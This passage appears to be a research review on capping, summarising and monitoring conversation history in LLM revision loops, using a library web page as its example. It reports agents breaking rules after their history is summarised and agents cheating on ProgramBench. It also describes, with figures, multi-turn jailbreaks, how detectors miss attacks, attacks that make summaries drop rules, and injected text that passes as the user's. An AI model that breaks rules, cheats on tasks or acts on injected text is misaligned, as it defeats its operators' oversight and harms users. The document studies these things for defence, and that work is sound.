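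| Test | Llama 3.1 70B, full | Llama 3.1 70B, short | Gemma 3 27B, full | Gemma 3 27B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard (mathematics) | 74.6 | 72.4 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 77.9 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 50.8 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 76.1 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 86.8 |

The short history did worse in four comparisons, better in three and the same in one, with an average loss of one percentage point. It also cut the input on the mathematics test by more than half for both models. But the comparison favors the cap more than it appears to, because only one piece of feedback had been discarded after four rounds. The experiment therefore mainly measured the effect of losing old drafts.

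The short history did worse in a longer test, where three smaller models worked through ten turns of logic puzzles with feedback on at most four wrong cells at a time. The policy with three pieces of feedback came last of the three methods tested, behind keeping the full history and having an editor correct the answer directly. This test is closer to the library's situation, where each round of comments covers only part of the page.

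Choi and colleagues then measured how the history affected the models' answers. At each turn of the puzzles, they generated a second answer from only the problem, the latest answer and its feedback, and compared it with the answer generated from the full history. Full history helped the models keep cells that were already correct, and this advantage grew over the turns. But it made two of the three models worse at fixing errors that the feedback had not mentioned. Its effect on errors that the feedback mentioned varied by model.

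*PaperBanana-Interact* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a loop that revises scientific diagrams. With no history beyond the latest diagram, the system scored 77.1 for meeting each turn's requirements, compared with 73.5 with full history. Its forgetting score was worse, at 14.7 compared with 11.6. Final quality was almost the same, at 58.0 without the history and 58.9 with all of it. With a summary of the history, final quality was 61.2.

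Both experiments suggest that a longer history makes a model more conservative, which helps the library when the page is right but hurts it when the page is wrong. If the same tendency applies to a planted link, full history would make the link harder to remove, just as it protects the opening hours. Neither experiment included an attacker, so this is an inference.

### Tasks that depend on the past

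Old rounds are more useful when the current state does not show how the system reached it. An agent on a website may need to know which pages it has already tried. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), adding earlier observations improved success for most models and settings and tended to reduce repeated actions, the reverse of what happened to the stuck models in Jiang and colleagues' main comparison. A draft contains most of what a reviser needs, but a web page has no record of the agent's failed attempts. *Read More, Think More* also tested keeping only the changes between successive pages, which used about a third of the tokens and still generally did better than keeping no history.

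Optimisation loops also need their history, because past trials are their evidence. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) removed parts of the history from an agent that searches for good reward functions. Removing past observations reduced performance more than removing the agent's own running notes. Performance usually fell less when the agent retrieved selected observations than when it had none, but it still fell. On an easier traffic task, every version did equally well, which the researchers attribute to dense feedback.

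Other systems can discard much of their history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models in multi-turn chats often answered about as well with much less context, such as only the last exchange. Old answers could even cause errors. In one example, a user asked to switch to a different plotting method, and the model wrongly carried over a setting from its previous answer. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents in five model configurations. Omitting older observations halved the cost compared with keeping everything, and the agents solved as many problems as they did with model-written summaries.

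Two smaller results also favour short histories. *ReCAP* (2025) found no significant loss when a planning agent stored fewer messages. In *CheeseBench* (2026), which gives models tasks based on experiments with rodents, a small model tended to do better with a shorter history. The benchmark ran only 15 trials per environment, so that result could easily be noise.

These results suggest that what a system keeps matters more than how much it keeps, and they do not support one value of k for every system. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) replaced the full history with a compact state learned for the task and found no systematic difference in success. The estimated change was +1.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.8 to +5.3). A cap on rounds instead chooses what to keep only by the age of the text.

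For the library, the loss may take several rounds to appear. In round 1, a visitor asks for a note on wheelchair access, and the model adds it in version 2. Under a three-round cap, the request drops out of the history after round 4, but the note stays on the page. In round 6, someone asks for a shorter page. The model can see the note but not the request behind it, so it may cut the note along with other text that looks optional.

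## How much history multi-turn attacks and their detectors need

In a multi-turn attack, an attacker can spread a demand over several comments, so no single turn has to look harmful. On the library's page, the attacker could use four comments, any of which a well-meaning visitor could have written. A comment in round 2 might ask for a section on local partners, and one in round 4 for the partners' web addresses. A comment in round 6 might then recommend a shop as a partner, and one in round 8 might ask the library to keep the section in every later version.

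The argument for a cap concerned a planted comment that has to stay in the context to do harm. In a multi-turn attack, the early comments can drop out after the model has acted on them. By round 7, for example, a three-round cap has removed the request for a partners' section, but the section is still on the page.

Most research on these attacks concerns jailbreaks in chat, where the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model should normally follow. The library's commenter has less authority and a milder goal, so the success rates do not carry over directly. The research is still useful for the library because it measures how much conversation history an attack needs.

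### Replaying the end of an attack

A cap can stop a multi-turn attack only if the attack depends on the text the cap removes. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured this dependence in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took the attacker's messages from a finished attack, removed the earliest ones and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies, and an automated judge scored how far the attack had got.

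Suppose the original attack had reached a score of v by turn j, and the last k messages on their own reach a score of ṽₖ. The effective horizon is

H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε }

where ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as a full recovery. H is therefore the smallest number of final messages that gets as far as the whole attack did. Dividing H by j gives a ratio for comparing attacks of different lengths, and a ratio of 1 means that the attack needed every message.

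Wei and colleagues applied the test to two automated attack methods, X-Teaming and TROJail, with a limit of five turns. For successful two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. Since a two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, the last message alone was enough in about 54 per cent of cases for X-Teaming and 64 per cent for TROJail. Longer attacks averaged between 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger run of X-Teaming on 1,500 harmful requests, 111 attacks succeeded at the fifth turn, with an average ratio of 0.51, meaning that about half of the messages were enough.

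This average limits how many of the attacks a cap could have disrupted. A ratio of 0.51 over five turns means the attacks needed about 2.6 messages on average. As every attack needs at least one, no more than 39 per cent of the 111 attacks can have needed all five. A three-round cap leaves the model with the current message and three earlier ones, so at least 61 per cent of the attacks would still have had every message they needed. Even a one-round cap would have left at least 22 per cent intact.

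The replay test can bias these figures in either direction. The same messages can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and the definition takes the shortest ending that works, so a lucky replay makes an attack look less dependent on its history. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. The test can also make an attack look more dependent on its history than it would be under a cap, because a replay removes more. Under a cap, the replies still in view were written when the model could read the earlier messages, much as versions 4 and 5 of the library's page were written when the planted comment was in the input. In a replay, the model writes those replies again without the earlier messages.

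The attacker may also have needed the dropped turns to find the later ones. Both methods adapt each message to the target's previous replies, so an early exchange can show the attacker what to ask next even if the replay works without it. The test measures how much history an attack needs once someone has found it. A cap on the model's history might make the search harder, although the attacker would still have complete notes.

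Five-turn trials are also weak evidence about a loop of fifty rounds. In the X-Teaming results, the average number of messages an attack needed rose from about 1.5 in two-turn attacks to 2.6 in five-turn attacks. If that number kept rising in proportion to the length of the attack, a fifty-round attack would need about 25 messages, and a three-round cap would break most such attacks. If it levelled off at three or four, the same cap would stop very few. The trials are too short to show which is more likely, but many-shot jailbreaking keeps gaining from extra examples, which is a reason not to assume that the number levels off.

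A shorter history can help the attacker. Wei and colleagues resumed failed X-Teaming attacks from each attack's most promising point. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.4 percentage points across six models when they left out the unneeded early messages, and by 10.5 points when they kept them.

### Keeping only the last scene or two

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, built conversations that gradually led a model towards a harmful answer. They then kept only the last one or two scenes (steps of the dialogue) of each conversation, without changing the attacker's final request. The model complied less often than it did with the full history, so capping the history would have weakened these attacks.

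However, the model complied less often with two scenes of history than with one, so the effect did not grow steadily as the history got shorter. Tightening the cap from two scenes to one would have made these attacks more effective. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation becomes noise once the opening that prepared for it is gone.

Li and colleagues also tested the attack on Llama 3 8B with the history removed, so that each request stood alone. The success rate, which had been 94.0 per cent with history, fell by 25.5 per cent. About 70 per cent of the attacks still succeeded, whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. This result supports the claim that history strengthened the attack, but that most of its strength came from the framing in each request and from repeated attempts. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that the failures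 fundamentally rely on accumulated history.

These results are compatible with the replay test. Wei and colleagues tested whether at least one short ending of each attack still worked, while Li and colleagues measured average compliance at fixed lengths. If truncation broke only some attacks, the average would fall even though many short endings still worked.

Old turns can also protect the model. When Li and colleagues inserted a refusal anywhere in the history, the model became less likely to comply later. The effect was strongest when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. A cap on history discards refusals along with the attacker's text, starting with the earliest. The five models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may respond differently to both refusals and attacker text in the history.

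### A peak near turn six

In *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) recommends limiting the length of conversations, based on how the harm in generated images changed from turn to turn. The study tested an attack called PAST2HARM on three image generators, and a language model rated the severity of the images over ten turns of escalating requests. The median severity rose until about turn six and then fell. Some late images opposed the harm the attacker had first requested. Mukhopadhyay infers that a limit could make such attacks require more effort.

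Such a limit would have to take effect before turn six to prevent the worst images. Microsoft's original five-turn limit for Bing would have done so, but a ten-turn limit would still include the most dangerous turns. These turn numbers may not transfer exactly, because the escalation started from a response in which the model had already complied.

The finding does not support keeping only the last k rounds, and may count against it. Mukhopadhyay attributes the late fall in severity to a kind of recovery that develops over a long history. If so, continually dropping early turns might prevent the model from ever recovering. The study tested no defence, so the recommended limit and the possible harm from truncation are both untested.

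### What one score should cover

If a cap leaves many multi-turn attacks intact, the system also needs a detector, a program that reads a conversation and flags signs of an attack. Giving the detector the same capped history as the generator would hide part of the evidence. In the library's round 9, a three-round window contains the recommendation of the shop and the request to keep the section, but neither of the two comments that created the section.

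Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested how much text a detector should examine at once. They started from GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with an agreeable opening, such as "Sure", and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a prompt by how closely its gradient matches a reference direction built from known unsafe prompts.

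To apply this to a conversation, the researchers built the Context Window Scanner. At every user turn t, it joins the last W user turns into one text, xₜ, and scores that text. The score for the whole conversation is the highest so far:

S = max { S(x₁), S(x₂), …, S(xₘ) }

where m is the number of user turns. With W = 1, the scanner judges only the latest turn each time. A larger W gives it a window of recent turns, and at the far end it judges all the user turns together. Even with W = 1, one suspicious turn is enough to flag the conversation for good. The detector then remembers the whole conversation as a single number, without rereading any of it.

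The test set had 537 attacks written by people and 2,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. A second set of 149 attacks came from Crescendo, an automated method that begins with harmless questions and escalates. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

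| Text behind each score | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user turn | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three user turns | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user turns together | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, more text made the detector worse at finding the human-written attacks. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless turns pull the gradient away from the unsafe direction. The gap was wider in conversations of seven or more user turns, where the detector scored 0.86 on single turns and 0.74 on all turns together. On Qwen, more text improved detection, although every setting was close to guessing, so dilution does not hold for all detectors.

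The detector did worse than guessing on Crescendo. With three or more turns, it scored ordinary conversations as more suspicious than successful attacks. Crescendo's messages are polite and formal, and the harmful content usually appears in the model's replies, which the scanner never reads, so even all the user turns together are only half of the conversation. The experiment is good evidence against combining many turns into one score, at least on Llama, but it does not show that a detector can ignore earlier turns.

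None of the settings was accurate enough to use alone. At a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of the harmless conversations, scoring single turns caught 51 per cent of the human-written attacks, and scoring everything together caught 32 per cent. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, scoring single turns would raise nearly 200 false alarms for each attack it caught. Calibration made an even larger difference than the choice of setting, as a threshold that flagged 8.7 per cent of artificial harmless conversations flagged 90.9 per cent of real harmless ones.

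### Detectors that follow the whole conversation

Two other systems use the complete conversation, including the model's replies, and reason about how it has developed. In *THRD* (2026), Ma, Xu and colleagues combine three judgements at every turn, each from a prompted language model. The first rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5. The second reads the conversation so far and decides whether it is building towards harm. The third decides whether the latest reply could help an attacker. The combined score for turn i is

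Fᵢ = Rᵢ + (1 − (Rᵢ − 1)/4) · Ωᵢ₋₁

where R is the rating of the current message and Ω combines the two other judgements, carried over from the previous turn. The bracket is 1 when the message looks harmless and 0 when it looks as dangerous as possible. History therefore matters most when the current message gives least away. The score also goes up if it has risen or held steady over consecutive turns. A middling score leads to a restricted answer and a high one to a refusal, after which THRD refuses everything else in the conversation.

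*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the answering model to do this work itself. Before each reply, the model checks the conversation for signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or an appeal to authority. It then writes an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's intent, scores both, and chooses whether to answer, answer within limits or decline. Because the detector is part of the generator, both necessarily use the same history.

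| System and target model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Harmless requests refused without it | Harmless requests refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THRD, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3–100% | 0.5–4.0% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| THRD, Llama 3 8B | 73.0–92.0% | 0.2–1.6% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 14.5% | 7.0% | 6.7% |

The THRD ranges cover two attack methods and two sets of harmful requests. The TRACE figures are averages over seven attack methods, two of which were not in its training data. TRACE's last two columns count any harmless request that the model did not answer in full. The systems faced different attackers and test sets, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a model can read the whole conversation without refusing far more often. The best competing defence in the TRACE tests, STAIR, let through 31.4 per cent of attacks and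 fully answered only 53.1 per cent of harmless requests.

Both teams measured false alarms by counting refusals of single harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. Those rates don't show how often a detector would wrongly stop a loop. A long, harmless conversation gives it many more chances to make a mistake, and in THRD one mistake blocks everything that follows. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, false alarms would stop about 10 per cent of harmless ten-round runs and 39 per cent of fifty-round runs. The evidence for TRACE is better, because it found almost no signs of manipulation at any turn of ordinary multi-turn conversations.

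Ma and colleagues removed parts of THRD to see what each contributed against X-Teaming on Llama 3 8B. When THRD did not judge the conversation so far, attack success rose from 1.59 to 26.07 per cent. When it did not judge replies, attack success rose to 17.07 per cent, which fits the Crescendo results, where a detector that never read the replies failed. With neither judgement, attack success reached 33.30 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the undefended model. Examining each message alone stopped more than half of the attacks, but stopping most of the rest required context.

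How much context they needed is less clear. THRD first refused at turn 1 in 18 per cent of attacks on Qwen and 29 per cent on Llama, and at turn 2 in a further 56 and 62 per cent. At turn 2, the history is only one earlier turn, so a short window would have held the same text. The ablation compared the full conversation with none of it and did not include partial histories. Ma and colleagues warn that attacks that are spread over much longer conversations could be harder to catch.

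The evidence from TRACE has the same limit. During attacks, it detected signs of manipulation in 4 per cent of first turns and 85 per cent of seventh turns. Either accumulated evidence or bolder requests in later turns could explain the rise. Attacks that succeed early may also end early, leaving mostly those that the model had resisted. Miah and colleagues did not test a version given only recent turns.

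Wei and colleagues trained a detector called TurnGate with rewards from the current turn alone instead of the whole remaining conversation. After they recalibrated its threshold, it performed almost as well. But TurnGate read the same dialogue in every version, so the experiment did not test the effect of hiding old turns from a detector.

### Separate histories for the generator and the detector

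A generator and a detector can receive different amounts of history. The program assembles the input for every call, so it can store the complete record Rₜ, show it to a detector D, and give the generator only the last k rounds, Hₜ:

yₜ = M(s ‖ q ‖ Hₜ), provided that D(Rₜ) = pass

If the detector does not approve the record, the program holds the newest comments for a person to check. This design keeps any benefit of giving the generator a short history, and the detector can still connect a comment in round 8 with one in round 2.

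The scanner results suggest that D should score each round separately and store the scores, so that old material cannot dilute a new warning. The THRD results suggest adding a second check that reads comments and outputs together. This check should run before the generator acts on a comment. THRD judges each reply only after sending it and uses that judgement at the next turn, which would be one round too late if the library emailed every version to subscribers.

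The detector should send the generator as little as possible, ideally just "pass" or "hold". If it wrote an explanation and the program passed that on, the explanation could quote an old comment and put it back into the carried history. Hostile text can still fool the detector, which has to read all of it. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew the format of TRACE's reasoning might try to manipulate it. TRACE also writes the answer, whereas a separate detector with no tools and no access to the page can at worst give the wrong verdict.

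This arrangement uses more tokens than full history alone. If each round takes up L tokens, a ten-round loop sends the generator 24L tokens of history under a three-round cap, and the detector reads another 45L. THRD took about 15 seconds per turn with one of its models and 22 with the other, and spent most of that time reading the conversation. That delay would annoy someone in a chat but would matter little for the library, which might collect comments for days between versions.

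None of these studies tested a generator with capped history alongside a detector with the full record, so the case for combining them is inferred from separate results. The detectors would also need a different target, because they look for requests that a model should refuse. A jailbreak detector would probably pass the four comments about the partners' section even if it were given all of them. The library would also have to give its detector the original task and have it check whether the comments together produced something on the page that the library never requested.

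## Summarised history: lost rules and retained injections

Even when the detector receives the full record, developers still have to choose what the generator receives. Many programs use compaction, which replaces the older rounds with a summary when the history passes a token threshold. The model that writes the summary is often the one that does the work. When the history passes the threshold again, the next summary covers the previous summary and the newer rounds.

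Suppose the library's program compacts the history after round 4 and again after round 8. With C for the summariser, the two summaries are

σ₁ = C(y₁ ‖ f₁ ‖ … ‖ y₄ ‖ f₄)

σ₂ = C(σ₁ ‖ y₅ ‖ f₅ ‖ … ‖ y₈ ‖ f₈)

A comment missing from σ₁ will also be missing from σ₂, unless someone repeats it or the page shows it. If each compaction kept a given rule with probability s, independently of the others, the rule would survive n compactions with probability sⁿ. Even if s were 0.9, the rule would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five compactions.

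The summary can leave out the librarian's rule from round 1 that the page must not link to shops. It can also keep the planted instruction from round 2 without saying that a visitor wrote it, so it looks like one of the library's own requirements.

### Rules that drop out

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless requests, and then received a request that the rule prohibited. Five of the rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 limit on purchases. The other four were safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the prohibited effect. Chen ran each task three times for every combination of seven models and seven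 conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After a single compaction, agents broke the rule in 30 per cent of episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation. Each model's figures are based on 27 episodes.

| Model | No rule given | Rule given, then compaction | Same, with planted text telling the summariser to omit the rule |
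|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 59 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 30 | 33 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 59 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 41 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 28 |

Chen points out that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule, and suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But with so few episodes, the gap between 59 and 37 per cent could easily be chance, and across all seven models, violations were less common after compaction than with no rule.

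Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether it was still in the summary. Chen had another model check the summaries for five of the seven agents, including the episodes with attacks on the summary. The violation rate was 0 per cent in the 90 episodes where the rule survived and 38 per cent in the 315 where it did not. A cruder keyword check covering all seven agents gave 1 and 43 per cent. By that check, agents whose summaries omitted the rule behaved much like agents that never had one, whose violation rate was 47 per cent.

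An experiment with GLM-5.1 makes it unlikely that this correlation exists because the rules that are easiest to omit are also the most tempting to break. When Chen gave the agent a summary that omitted a rule, it broke that rule in 60 per cent of trials. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, the rate was zero. It was also zero with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not explain the violations.

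Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies but only 6 for safety norms. A model may refuse to delete a production database even without a rule against it, so the smaller increase doesn't show that summaries preserved safety norms better. The library's ban on shop links is like a company policy, because once the rule is lost, nothing else would make a model refuse the link.

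The increase also depended on how the rule reached the agent. In a test with three models and the five company policies, compaction caused no increase when the rule was in the system message, which the program preserved. The increase was 50 points when the rule came from a user, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when it came from a tool. The program would preserve the librarian's rule if it were in the system instruction, but because the rule is a comment in round 1, it goes to the summariser with everything else.

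When Chen cut the summary length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Repeated compaction had a larger effect on violations, which reached 78 per cent after four compactions.

A cap that kept only the most recent text did even worse than an ordinary summary, with a violation rate of 38 per cent against 26 per cent in the same comparison. A method that always kept the oldest turn had no violations. The rule came first in these tests, which is the worst position under a cap and the best for a method that protects the beginning.

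### The summariser and the agent

One model can write the summary and another can act on it. Chen tested every pairing of three models on the five company policies, with 15 episodes per pairing. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
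| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's near-perfect record in the main test came largely from its summaries. With a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, GLM broke the rule in about half the episodes, while all three agents did well with GLM's summaries.

The table shows that violations depended more on the summariser than on the agent, but it doesn't support Chen's conclusion that the agent made no difference. Averaged over agents, the violation rate was 60 per cent with DeepSeek's summaries and 9 per cent with GLM's. As agents, DeepSeek averaged 55 per cent and Claude 29 per cent. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did, so a cautious agent can still limit the damage from a poor summary.

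### Attacks on the summary and pinned rules

The summariser reads everything in the older rounds, including text from strangers, so untrusted content can bias what it leaves out. In the main test, a fixed piece of planted text did no more harm overall than ordinary compaction, but its effect varied by model. GLM's violation rate rose from 0 to 22 per cent, while Claude's fell from 19 to 0. Chen also tried several versions of the attack on three models and kept the most effective version for each. With those versions, violation rates on the company policies were 65 per cent for Claude, 85 per cent for GLM and 100 per cent for DeepSeek. Claude's resistance to the fixed text was therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who could try again.

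In Chen's defence, called pinning, the program stores the rule separately from the history being summarised, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token history. No model broke a pinned rule in the main test, with or without the two fixed attacks. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in the full history without pinning.

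Pinning can also fail when recent text falsely claims that the operator has withdrawn the rule. Agents shown such a claim broke the pinned rule in 17 per cent of 60 episodes. The rate was 10 per cent when the pinned text also stated that nothing in the conversation could override it, but a difference of four episodes could be chance. When the false claim had already gone through the summariser, agents broke the rule only 2 per cent of the time. Chen argues that the model cannot reliably tell a genuine operator from an imitation while messages from both arrive in the same stream of text.

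The program also has to recognise a rule before pinning it, and Chen's method covers only rules that can be quoted. The librarian's ban on shop links is easy to quote. If she had instead removed three shop links without comment, the rule would exist only as a pattern in her edits, and Chen's method would not cover it.

### Longer tasks and real users

Chen's sessions were short and artificial, and each ended with a direct request to break the rule. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on tasks that can run for hours. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must write its own version of a program that it can run but not read. To prevent cheating, the agent is told not to copy the original, access the internet, or derive its implementation from the original. These three rules appear only once, in the first user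 message, so after compaction the agent has them only if the summary repeats them.

On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summariser's instructions included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. A model counted the rules, and its counts closely matched a human check of 110 summaries. Most of the disagreements suggested that the true losses were slightly higher.

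It is clear that summaries lose rules, but less clear that the loss grows over successive compactions. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The models that lost the most rules also compacted most often. At the lowest threshold, runs averaged about 5 compactions for Claude, 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The average for the thirtieth compaction therefore probably comes mostly from GPT-5.3-Codex, which lost nearly all the rules anyway. Some of the apparent compounding may only reflect which models remain in the average at later compactions.

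Task scores did little to reveal the lost rules. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores were nearly the same whether the program compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can reread its code on disk after compaction, but a rule about how to do the work may exist only in the conversation. Lindenbauer and colleagues had earlier compared summarising history with omitting observations, but their comparison could not have revealed this problem because both methods kept the original task prompt.

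Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, from which they extracted 269 user constraints. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them. It lost 6.2 per cent of descriptions of features to build, 35.9 per cent of instructions on how to work, and 36.8 per cent of limits on what the agent could touch. On the library's page, the model can still see the result of a visitor's request for larger type. It can't recover the ban on shop links this way, because a page that obeys the ban looks the same as a page that never had it.

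The overall survival rate was much higher than in COMPINT, an earlier benchmark that Salle and colleagues cite, where about 17 per cent of user constraints survived. COMPINT used mostly open models and simulated compaction by cutting transcripts at 100,000 tokens. The loss rate depends on the models and the set-up, so Chen's 30 per cent is not a general estimate.

Salle and colleagues also found no evidence that losing the rules led agents to cheat. Cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, when the agents still had the rules in full. Cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to repeat them in its summary. Chen shows that a missing rule changes what an agent does when someone asks for the prohibited action, but the effect on long tasks where nobody asks is still unmeasured.

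### Keeping rules by type

A third study, *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026), tested summaries of the standing instructions that developers write for coding agents, using 20 real configurations from public code repositories. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve the configurations' length with Claude Code's compaction command. Although the prompt asked the model to keep every safety rule word for word, only 53 per cent of the rules survived the first round and 10 per cent survived five rounds. Three other models kept 45 to 52 per cent after one round.

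Cutting the text in half worked about as well as summarising it. On a larger set of 50 configurations, keeping the first half preserved 50 per cent of the rules and keeping the last half preserved 58 per cent. The scoring may explain part of the poor result for summaries, because Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any output that exceeded its length limit before they counted the rules. A summary that kept every rule but ran too long would have lost those at the end. The test therefore measures how many rules survive a strict length limit, and working products may have looser limits.

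Zerhoudi and colleagues propose sorting the text before compressing it. Their system, TypeCompact, classifies each line as a rule, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a record of a past event. It keeps rules and procedures unchanged, shortens the rest, and raises an alarm if a rule goes missing or the protected text does not fit. It kept all the rules when the text was compressed to half its original length, 95 per cent at a quarter and 80 per cent at a tenth. It kept only about half of the beliefs and preferences, even at half length.

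TypeCompact's reported 96 per cent survival over five rounds is harder to interpret. Five successive halvings would leave about 3 per cent of the original text, but TypeCompact lost a fifth of the rules when it cut the text to a tenth in one step. The five-round results for TypeCompact and Claude may therefore come from texts of different lengths.

The success rates also count only the rules that the classifier recognised, and many rules look like plain facts. A note that a patient is allergic to penicillin, for example, is a rule about prescribing, although it contains no command. On rules phrased this way, a search for typical wording such as "never" recognised none, and a simple request to a language model recognised 62 per cent. Asking the model instead whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised this to 90 per cent.

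Planted instructions create the opposite problem, because they often look like rules. The visitor's demand to keep the link in every later version is phrased more like a rule than the librarian's statement of fact would be. A program that protects every apparent rule could keep the injection in the input for the rest of the loop. TypeCompact reduces this risk by giving less weight to text from tools and retrieved documents than to text from the system or the user. This requires a record of where each line came from.

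### Rules that weaken in full view

Keeping the full history preserves the rule's text, but the model may still follow the rule less reliably as the history grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each agent worked on a simulated server fault and read a policy file in its second turn. The file contained three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the agent had to write a long report that tested all eight rules at once.

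The clearest decline was in Mistral Large 3, which obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of reports at turn 5 but 33 per cent at turn 16, though it always included the required incident number. Among the four models with results for individual rules, three followed prohibitions less reliably than requirements, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed both almost perfectly throughout. Requirements may be easier to keep following because each response that satisfies one adds an example to the history, whereas obeying a prohibition, such as the ban on shop links, leaves no visible example. Gamage did not test this explanation.

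The number of turns had almost no effect once Gamage accounted for the amount of text. In one condition, the program added descriptions of 20 extra tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. In the two models where Gamage compared these with neutral text of similar length, the content of the descriptions accounted for 62 to 100 per cent of the effect. Irrelevant text may therefore do less harm than text that resembles part of the job. Most of the history in a revision loop is comments and drafts, which resemble part of the job.

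All eight rules concerned formatting, which made violations easy to count but limits what can be concluded about security. A model may follow a ban on bullet points less reliably than a ban on revealing passwords, and Gamage has not yet tested that. Chen's agents never broke a rule while they had the full history, but the only length reported was 5,900 tokens, compared with up to 35,000 in Gamage's trials. That difference in length may explain why the two results differ.

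Gamage recommends repeating the rules before compliance drops, which amounts to pinning them in a history that the program never compacts. Repetition could also help with new rules. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) describes small models that follow an outdated preference from a long history instead of the user's latest statement. If the librarian changed a rule in round 9, eight rounds of comments and drafts based on the old rule could lead the model to keep following it.

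### Injections that lose their source

A summary can also preserve an injected instruction while removing the evidence that it came from an outsider. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, traced one cause to how some coding agents prepare a conversation for the summariser. These agents record whether each message came from the user, the model or a tool in a separate field, but then join all the messages into one string and mark each speaker with an ordinary text label. If a web page or file imitates the user's label, nothing in the string distinguishes the attacker's words from the user's.

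Dabirsiaghi, of the security company Pixee, planted a false claim that the user had already approved a command in text that the agent would read as tool output. The tests used each agent's actual summary prompt and method of preparing the conversation, with three models and 15 trials per agent.

| How the agent passes messages to the summariser | Agents | Summaries that recorded the false approval as the user's |
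|---|---|---|
| One string with text labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| One string with text labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| One string with text labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Separate messages with a role field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

When no approval was planted, no summary recorded one. In a separate test of the label's effect with pi, the planted text passed as the user's in 87 per cent of trials with the imitation label and 6 per cent without it. The attack can work without the summariser obeying the attacker, because the summariser is correctly recording what appears to be a user's instruction. In the agents that kept the role field, the planted text often stayed in the summary too, but it was recorded as something the agent had read in a document.

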